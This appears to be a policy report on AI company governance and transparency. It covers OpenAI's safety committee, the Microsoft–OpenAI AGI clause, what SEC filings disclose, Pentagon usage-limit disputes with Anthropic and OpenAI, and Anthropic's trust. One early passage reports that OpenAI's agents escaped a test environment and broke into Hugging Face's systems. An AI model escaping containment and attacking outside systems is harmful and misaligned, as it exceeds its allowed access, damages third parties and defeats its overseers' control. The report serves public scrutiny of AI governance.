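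The best evidence that the safety committee uses its powers came from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argued that the leading AI companies all end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal structure. Kolter's testimony is evidence against that view, but it isn't decisive because it doesn't show how long the delays were or what they cost. The public also learned of the delays only because Musk had sued.

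The committee's role in OpenAI's worst security failure is still unknown. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs, and it found no evidence that the committee's part-time members had dedicated staff.

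OpenAI met the deadline for appointing a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thought that the rest of the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult when so many of the Foundation's documents are private.

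The *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the "bare minimum" and said it came at the last minute. The first criticism is fair, since the agreement required exactly two directors out of 11, but the second is weak because OpenAI made the appointment seven weeks before the deadline. The *Report Card* was also too quick to accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, based on the edited tax return that Fortune reported. The memorandum defined the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on that point.

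OpenAI had not published its first annual report when Not For Private Gain released its assessment in September. The coalition expected one soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published a report since. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but gives no date for the first, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to cover, among other things, each time the safety committee delayed a model, the committee's resources, and how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts between the two.

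OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to either assessment. Its general position, which Taylor stated when the restructuring closed, is that it has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. But at the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain reasonably found this worrying, because the attorneys general had insisted on keeping the safety committee at the Foundation.

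The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a press release of 6 May, urged Bonta to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from the trial. Bonta can't end the memorandum alone, because termination requires both parties' written consent. But he agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing material, so proof that OpenAI had misled his office could let him object after all. When California sued the Foundation and the PBC in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relied on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law instead.

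## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI can usually change its contract with Microsoft without notifying the attorneys general, even though for years the contract contained one of OpenAI's best-known safeguards for its mission. Under this safeguard, the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. The companies agreed to the clause in 2019, added a profit test in 2023, gave outside experts a role in October 2025 and removed most of what was left in April 2026. The public learned about the profit test from leaked documents and about the later changes from blog posts. The original contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit.

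### What the clause did

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it got exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents in early 2026. The deal was awkward for a nonprofit that had promised to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI explained that it needed money for computing power and that building a product would have changed its focus. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the 2019 announcement, which said OpenAI would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies".

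As a safeguard, Microsoft's licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology. Microsoft could sell products built on OpenAI's earlier systems but not on AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI's website later listed this exclusion among the features of its structure that kept the mission first. The idea was that a system able to do most paid work would be too powerful for any investor to have a claim on. If no investor had a claim, the nonprofit could share AGI widely, restrict it or decline to sell it at all. The clause supplemented OpenAI's profit cap, which limited how much money investors could take out of the company.

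Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost if AGI had been declared. Willison writes that its commercial rights would have become "null and void", while GeekWire wrote that it would have lost access to future models. The 2019 wording fits GeekWire's version better, since a licence for pre-AGI technology would presumably still cover the older models after AGI arrived.

OpenAI also paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20% (Slashdot, *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*), and by October 2025 the companies were describing that arrangement as lasting until AGI. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so if the 20% applied to all of it, a declaration of AGI would have saved OpenAI at least $4 billion a year.

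OpenAI stood to profit from declaring that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could make that decision and that Microsoft was worried about a premature one. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* called it "almost inevitable" that the theoretical debate would end in a contractual dispute. The risk that OpenAI would declare AGI too late got less attention. To use the clause, the board would have had to cut off OpenAI's largest investor, which also supplied much of its computing power, and it might well have put that off for as long as it could.

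### A definition in dollars

The 2019 contract runs to 36 pages and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which cites the trial exhibits. The wording is almost the same as in OpenAI's public 2018 charter. It works as a statement of ambition, but two companies with billions of dollars at stake could argue for years about what counts as "most" work.

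In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had since agreed on a more concrete definition. According to documents OpenAI had given its investors, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition, not a replacement. Maxwell (2024), in *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'*, dates the agreement to 2023, which would mean it became public one to two years later.

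The profit test weakened the safeguard considerably. Under the 2019 definition, the board could have withheld a system from Microsoft as soon as it judged that the system outperformed people at most work. Under the 2023 version, the system also had to be able to earn the investors everything they were owed. The board wouldn't have had to wait for the profits, because the test concerned what OpenAI's systems could earn. But it would have needed a forecast of $100 billion in profits from a company that didn't then expect an annual profit until 2029.

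The threshold may also have been moving. California Insider reported from the trial that Microsoft told its board in January 2023 to expect a target return of $92 billion, about seven times its $13 billion investment. The target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. If the definition of AGI depended on what investors were entitled to rather than on a fixed sum, each increase in their cap would also have raised the threshold for AGI.

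The same evidence suggests that the 20% increases compound, which earlier press reports on the profit cap had left unclear. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, noted that the increases would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years. That is true only if they compound, since adding 20% of the original sum each year would take five years to double it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the return could just as well have been zero or negative.

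Journalists reported conflicting accounts of whether the clause still applied to the licence. A source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, also published by The Information, that OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access before 2030 if it decided that the AI could outsmart humans. GeekWire's account, which draws on court documents, supports their version.

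### The expert panel

By 2025 each company could block something the other wanted. OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI, and Microsoft could stop OpenAI from restructuring because the 2019 agreement gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure. Those decisions needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that these rights covered the conversion to a public benefit corporation. More than six years after the companies announced the investment, GeekWire found the 85% figure in an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019.

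On 11 September 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in a three-sentence joint statement (Microsoft, 2025) that they had signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding and were working on a final contract. They disclosed no terms, but court documents later showed that the memorandum already set Microsoft's stake at 32.5%, before new investors diluted it, and gave the companies 45 days to finish the contract.

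OpenAI published the terms 47 days later, when it completed its recapitalization. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, but would spread the payments over a longer period.

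The extension of Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI mattered more for the mission than the panel, which got most of the attention. OpenAI had promised since 2019 to exclude AGI from the licence, but the licence covered it from 28 October 2025. The panel could still affect whether Microsoft's rights were exclusive, how long Microsoft could use the research methods and when the revenue share ended, but it could no longer keep the technology from Microsoft.

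The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies hadn't named the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would apply. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella made clear they didn't share a definition. The announcement also mentioned limits on the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology. It gave no figures, saying only that the limits were far above what the leading models then needed.

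The companies wrote that Microsoft could "now independently pursue AGI" and that OpenAI was "now able to release open weight models" that met certain capability criteria. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.) The word "now" implies that the earlier contract had restricted both activities. A limit on releasing models openly is a mission-relevant contract term, much like the one that stopped Larkspur, the invented developer, from publishing its safety research. OpenAI had initially promised to share its work, but it mentioned this restriction only when announcing that it had been relaxed.

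### February and April 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new investment and partners. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and that its cloud business would be the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Because this looked like a possible breach of Microsoft's rights, both companies posted a joint statement the same day. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the October terms still applied and that the contractual definition of AGI, along with the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, "remains the same". Outsiders could not check this because the companies had published neither the definition nor the details of the process.

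The assurance held for 59 days, until OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April. OpenAI would share the same percentage of revenue with Microsoft through 2030, subject to a cap on the total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, Foley and The Verge all took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

| Term | Before 28 October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
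| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Not stated |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Reportedly through 2030, but only for pre-AGI technology | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's use of research methods | Not public | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not stated |
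| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20% of revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Some share of revenue | Not stated | None |
| Cloud services | API (developers' access to the models) only on Microsoft's Azure cloud; Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | API only on Azure until AGI; no right of first refusal | Any cloud, but products normally launch first on Azure |

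The clause may still have some effect, so Willison was right to add "as far as I can tell". The companies mentioned neither the panel nor the research methods in the April announcement, so Microsoft's access to those methods might still end early if the panel verified AGI.

The companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership and give both sides flexibility and certainty. They didn't explain why AGI should no longer affect the payments, although there was a good argument for the change. When billions of dollars a year depended on a declaration of AGI, OpenAI had a reason to make it too early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, and a judgement that affects everyone else shouldn't rest on either motive. Commercial motives probably mattered more than this argument. The new contract allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through Amazon and Google, and a firm limit on payments to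 Microsoft could appeal to investors in a share offering.

They also left out the size of the cap. About two weeks later, The Information reported a figure of $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the figure or get a response from either company, according to The Standard. Paying 20% of its revenue, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after earning $190 billion. That would take more than nine years at its 2025 revenue, but less than four if it averaged $50 billion a year. Without knowing the size of the cap, an outsider reading the official announcement couldn't tell whether OpenAI had won a large concession or almost none.

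### What Microsoft told its shareholders

OpenAI files no periodic reports. Microsoft has filed them throughout this period, but that didn't guarantee disclosure. The companies closed a second deal, worth up to $2 billion, in March 2021, and Microsoft didn't reveal it until January 2023. A company of Microsoft's size could easily treat $2 billion as immaterial, even though the same amount could decide OpenAI's future.

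*Microsoft starts talking about OpenAI, but disclosures still fall far short* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2025) quotes a short passage on the partnership from Microsoft's annual report of July 2025. Microsoft told shareholders that it was a major investor in OpenAI, that the two had "reciprocal revenue-sharing arrangements", and that it had rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property in its own products. It didn't mention in that passage that a declaration of AGI could end those rights, although The Information had reported this seven months earlier.

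Microsoft described the AGI terms in a blog post in October 2025. The next day, its *Form 8-K* (2025) attached a copy of the post but not the contract, so the filing put the terms on the SEC's database without adding any new ones. Microsoft furnished the post under Item 7.01, which covers information that a company chooses to share with the whole market, rather than Item 1.01, which covers new material contracts. It also stated that the information was not "filed" for the purposes of Section 18 of the Exchange Act, which lets investors sue over false statements in filed documents. The general ban on securities fraud still applied.

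In its filings, Microsoft also disclosed that losses from its investment in OpenAI had cut its net income for the quarter by $3.1 billion, compared with $523 million a year earlier. In the quarterly report that followed, it said it had paid $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised.

These figures let outsiders estimate OpenAI's financial results, which it didn't publish. Under the equity method of accounting, an investor with significant influence over a company records its share of that company's profit or loss. Dividing $3.1 billion by Microsoft's 27% stake gives a quarterly loss at OpenAI of about $11.5 billion, the figure in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. heise online's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* put the loss at up to $12.1 billion. Both estimates are rough, since using the 32.5% stake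 that Microsoft held before the latest funding rounds gives about $9.5 billion, and the $3.1 billion is an after-tax effect on income.

Such figures can easily mislead. For the next quarter, the last three months of 2025, Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI had added $7.6 billion to its net income. This came from a "dilution gain" produced by the recapitalization, not from OpenAI becoming profitable. An investor can record such a gain when a company issues new shares at a high price, because the investor then owns a smaller percentage of a more valuable company.

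In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45%, or about $281 billion, of its $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. The companies' joint statement in February did not disclose the size of that dependence. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026, published after the April amendment, put its revenue from commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, at $24.1 billion and the amount OpenAI still owed it at $6.0 billion (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the following quarter, OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, or about 11% (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

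Microsoft described the AGI terms on its blog, where it could choose what to include, and gave the sums mainly in its filings, where accounting rules applied. The filings included a great deal about OpenAI's losses but little about who could use AGI.

### Ordinary business and blacked-out terms

The exception for ordinary business applies to quarterly and annual reports as well as Form 8-K, so a listed company usually doesn't have to attach such a contract to those reports, however big the contract is. The exception doesn't apply if the business substantially depends on the contract, for example because one customer buys most of what the company sells or because the company relies materially on a licence. It also generally doesn't cover contracts with directors, officers or major shareholders, unless the contract is immaterial in amount or significance.

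Microsoft's main business is selling cloud computing and licensing software, so most of its agreement with OpenAI looks like ordinary business. A customer that provides 11% of revenue is very large, but it doesn't buy the major part of what Microsoft sells. The licence is less clearly ordinary business, because Microsoft built Copilot, its AI assistant, on OpenAI's models. The investment is also harder to classify. The $13 billion that Microsoft promised was about 2% of its total assets in mid-2025, but the stake it received was worth $135 billion, more than a fifth of those assets. Microsoft gave no reason in its October filing for using Item 7.01, and a lawyer could have defended either choice.

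A company that has to attach a contract to an SEC filing can still redact immaterial terms that it treats as confidential. Until 2019 it generally had to ask the SEC's permission first, but now it decides for itself. It must mark each redaction with brackets and note on the first page that it has left things out, and SEC staff can ask to see the full text.

The test is whether a term is material to the company that files the contract, which may not be the company whose mission is at stake. If Larkspur's cloud supplier were a small listed firm that got 60% of its revenue from Larkspur, it would have to file the contract. Investors in the supplier would want to know how long the deal lasts and how Larkspur could leave it, but the filing could plausibly black out the supplier's right to block Larkspur's safety publications, since that right brings in no money. If the supplier were as large as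 Microsoft, it might never file the contract.

If OpenAI offered shares to the public, it would probably have to attach its agreement with Microsoft to its registration statement, because it depends heavily on Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft is one of its largest shareholders. OpenAI is expected to list in the first half of 2027, and the public might then be able to read the April 2026 amendment for the first time, with some parts redacted.

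### The criticism and Microsoft's answer

Most critics of Microsoft's reporting have written about accounting. In October 2025, Tom's Hardware complained in *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense* that the latest annual report put the losses from OpenAI into a single line with no breakdown. It also objected that Microsoft didn't classify OpenAI as a related party, a status that brings extra disclosure, even though it used an accounting method meant for companies it could significantly influence. Usvyatsky and McKenna called the October disclosures "very selective" and noted that Microsoft hadn't explained how the revenue share worked. Ten months later, Prior complained that shareholders could see the revenue from OpenAI but not the profit margin on it.

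These objections are reasonable, but the critics also missed things. Tom's Hardware wrote that the annual report never mentioned OpenAI by name, but the passage Usvyatsky and McKenna quoted does name it. Usvyatsky and McKenna first thought that Microsoft had never mentioned revenue sharing before October 2025, until a reader pointed them to that passage. If people who study company accounts for a living can overlook a paragraph in Microsoft's annual report, most of the public is unlikely to find it.

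Microsoft doesn't appear to have answered these critics directly. The closest it came was in its October 2025 earnings release, where it wrote that it reported the effect of OpenAI separately to help investors understand its performance and business trends. It has since disclosed more, including the revenue and the unpaid bills, which partly addresses the complaints about accounting. Nobody in this debate was asking Microsoft to tell the public how a change in the AGI clause might affect OpenAI's mission, and securities law gave it little reason to do so voluntarily.

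### Other listed partners

Other companies have disclosed terms of their deals with AI developers for their own reasons. When the chip maker AMD agreed in October 2025 to supply OpenAI, it reported to the SEC that OpenAI could acquire up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI would earn them in stages as it installed up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price passed certain targets. AMD's shareholders needed to know because the new shares would dilute their own. The public also learned from these terms that OpenAI had a financial reason to favour AMD as a supplier.

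Amazon's reports are more like Microsoft's. Amazon disclosed pre-tax gains of $9.5 billion from its investments in Anthropic for the third quarter of 2025, but it has described their commercial arrangement in little more than a sentence, saying that it is mainly for cloud services and includes the use of Amazon's chips.

SoftBank, an investment group listed in Tokyo, gave the most useful warning. On 1 April 2025, it announced that it would lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, and that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't complete its restructuring by the end of the year. GeekWire's court documents confirm that the financing depended on the recapitalization, which in turn needed Microsoft's approval. SoftBank had to explain the condition because its own shareholders would be providing much of the money. Anyone who read the announcement therefore knew, 210 days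 before OpenAI completed the recapitalization, that its directors would be deciding the future of nonprofit control under a deadline, with up to $20 billion at stake.

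## Usage limits in US military contracts, 2026

Customers, like investors, can press a developer to change its terms. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its models, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare. These contract terms are tied to the company's mission because a developer that promises to build AI for humanity's benefit has to decide which military uses to allow.

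### Anthropic keeps two limits

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, which the policy for ordinary customers restricted more tightly. The Claude Gov policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used the model.

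In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. In a memo on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. He also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in The Hacker News, *Pentagon Designates Anthropic*, 2026).

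Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later.

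Because the two sides were arguing in the press, the public knew about the proposed deletion while Anthropic could still refuse it. The public rarely learns about changes to contract terms that early.

### Two designations, two courts

A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems when an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March.

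In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had violated the law it used to make one of the designations. The whole justification was a four-page memo, and Anthropic saw the documents supporting the designation only after it sued. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and written, "I think we are very close here."

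On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

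Neither court ordered the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin (2026) wrote in the March injunction that the Pentagon remained free to switch suppliers. By September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

Outsiders learned more from the lawsuits than they would have from any reporting rule. Emails about the negotiation became part of the court record, and Lin used them to set out who asked for each change and when.

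### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

On 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It published excerpts from the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it quoted allowed the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", close to the wording that Anthropic had turned down.

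The Decoder reported that employees quickly questioned the deal in public and that some ChatGPT users switched to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. Critics thought the Pentagon could still conduct mass surveillance under the contract. On 2 March, Altman announced new wording for the contract in a message he had first written for OpenAI's staff. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the wording but had not formally signed it.

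OpenAI explained that it wanted to make its principles "as clear as possible", without mentioning the backlash. But TechRadar quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as acknowledging that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI might make legal surveillance possible.

The new wording supplements the first version and does not replace it.

| Point | Wording published on 28 February | Wording added on 2 March | Effect |
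| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | "unconstrained monitoring" | "domestic surveillance", including "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" | Monitoring no longer has to be unconstrained to break the rule |
| Intent | Not mentioned | "intentionally", "deliberate" | Incidental monitoring may fall outside the new ban |
| Data | "private information" | Includes "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" | Data bought from brokers clearly counts |
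| People | "U.S. persons" | "U.S. persons and nationals" | Slightly wider, but still leaves out most foreign visitors |
| Existing law | "as consistent with these authorities" | "Consistent with applicable laws" | Little, since the Pentagon could still argue that lawful surveillance is allowed |
| Pentagon's reading | None | "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" | Puts the Pentagon's interpretation on record |
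| Autonomous weapons | Ban applies where law, regulation or policy "requires human control" | Nothing new | None |

Suppose a military analyst buys location data from a broker and asks the model to list everyone who attended a protest in Chicago. Under the first wording, the Pentagon could have argued that data anyone can buy isn't private, and that monitoring approved by a lawyer isn't unconstrained. The added wording makes both arguments much weaker. But if the analyst tracks a foreign suspect and the model names the Americans who met that person, the Pentagon could still argue that it never deliberately tracked the Americans.

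The weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's red line, which has no exceptions. The clause applies only where some rule requires human control, and the Pentagon writes many of those rules itself. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes wouldn't loosen it. The published excerpt only partly supports this. It gives the date of one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but doesn't specify which version of the other laws and policies it mentions applies.

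OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards. It would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, and it argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. It could reasonably argue that this arrangement was stronger than Anthropic's, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude. But outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's safeguards work on a classified network.

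OpenAI and Altman also gave different accounts of what it would take to serve the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service, and that serving them would require a new agreement. Altman's version, which Townhall reproduced, required only "a follow-on modification to our contract". The contract language OpenAI quoted doesn't include the Pentagon's promise, so readers can't tell whether it is binding.

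OpenAI is unlikely to have misquoted a contract that the Pentagon also has, so the published excerpts are good evidence that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and that its first surveillance clause had gaps it later tried to close. The excerpts don't show how the contract defines surveillance, which clause prevails if two conflict, who decides whether the Pentagon has crossed a limit, or whether the parties have changed the wording since. OpenAI said it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it didn't publish the termination clause.

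OpenAI disclosed the first clauses after only about a day and published the amendment before the parties had signed it. As a private developer, it didn't have to publish either text, but it chose to because it needed to persuade its staff and users that it hadn't simply taken the deal Anthropic refused.

### What the public can see of a federal contract

The US government publishes basic data about most of its contracts but rarely the contracts themselves.

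| Part of the contract | Public by default? |
| --- | --- |
| Supplier, value, dates and a short description | Usually, in federal databases, though the Pentagon delays its data by 90 days and leaves out classified awards |
| Invitation to bid | Usually, if the work is unclassified and open to competition |
| Standard clauses | Yes, in the published procurement regulations |
| Negotiated terms, including usage limits | No, but anyone can request them |
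| The supplier's proposal | No, unless the contract incorporates it, and then only on request |
| Classified annexes | No |
| Terms between the main contractor and its suppliers | No, and the agency may not have a copy |

The final row matters for AI because the military often gets models through another company. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov through partner platforms, and the Pentagon's partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Prototype deals can be even harder to follow because the Pentagon may sign them outside the ordinary procurement rules.

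Anyone can ask an agency for a contract under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the agency can withhold some parts. These include properly classified information, information protected by another statute (such as most suppliers' proposals), trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and internal drafts and advice. The Supreme Court widened the exemption for trade secrets and commercial information in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, by no longer requiring proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

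Before an agency releases commercial information, it normally lets the supplier object. A developer would find it hard to claim confidentiality for a clause it had already posted on its website, but it could still claim it for the surrounding definitions. Pentagon contracts may also require the supplier to get approval before it publishes anything about the work, so a developer can't always release the full text of its contract on its own.

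The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had heavily redacted many of the pages. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which discovered xAI's charter amendment, helped with the lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported on the documents on 8 September, about 14 months after the companies signed the original deals.

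One of the documents, an updated version of OpenAI's contract, caused a dispute. In it, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely turns down a request. Such a term could undermine a usage limit without changing its wording, since a developer can enforce its limits partly through the model's refusals. OpenAI said that the document was a draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the signed contract didn't contain it.

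*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and that the Pentagon had not marked the document as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Another document shows that both parties agreed on 6 February to an "expanded" version with the same number, which fits OpenAI's account if the parties had removed the disputed phrase by then. The released pages don't establish which text is the final contract, so the public can remain unsure even after a successful FOIA request.

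The terms for other developers were harder to find. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its internal AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini. Hegseth's January memo suggests that the contracts allow any lawful use. It does not indicate whether xAI or Google negotiated limits of their own, and a week later The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network contracts.

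### Flexible terms and published terms

The government's best argument for flexible terms is that elected officials and the people they appoint should decide how the military uses lawful tools. A commander can't easily plan around a supplier's policy, especially if policies vary between suppliers. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders, at a December meeting, had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of "operational uncertainty" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

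The argument is strong against case-by-case approval but weaker against a fixed limit that both sides know in advance. Anthropic replied that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that it did not want a role in operational decisions. According to the court record, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the military had deployed it, which also weakens the fear that a supplier could switch off a model in battle. The Pentagon can also buy from another supplier if it dislikes a limit.

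The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that military AI has developed with "minimal transparency". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned that layers of opacity will make it harder to understand how military AI affects people in conflict zones. Brown, who defended OpenAI's new wording, also thought people shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies.

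The Pentagon could accept this criticism without giving up flexibility, because a clause that allows all lawful uses works just as well when it is public. The Pentagon has good reasons to hide which systems run a model, what data they contain and how they might fail. But a foreign enemy would learn almost nothing useful from a limit on watching Americans, and OpenAI has already published one. The Pentagon would lose little by posting the usage clauses of its unclassified AI contracts, with their definitions, each time it signs or amends a contract.

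## Anthropic's voting structure: from private trust to public prospectus

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, but the agreement governing it did not become public until 26 October 2026. By then Anthropic wanted to sell shares, and the rules for public offerings, not its own preferences, determined what it published.

### What outsiders could learn before the offering

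In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said the trust would hold a special class of stock, Class T, which carried no claim on profits but gave the trust the right to elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of board seats the trust filled would grow in stages, as time passed and the company raised more money, and would reach a majority within four years. Anthropic also named the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

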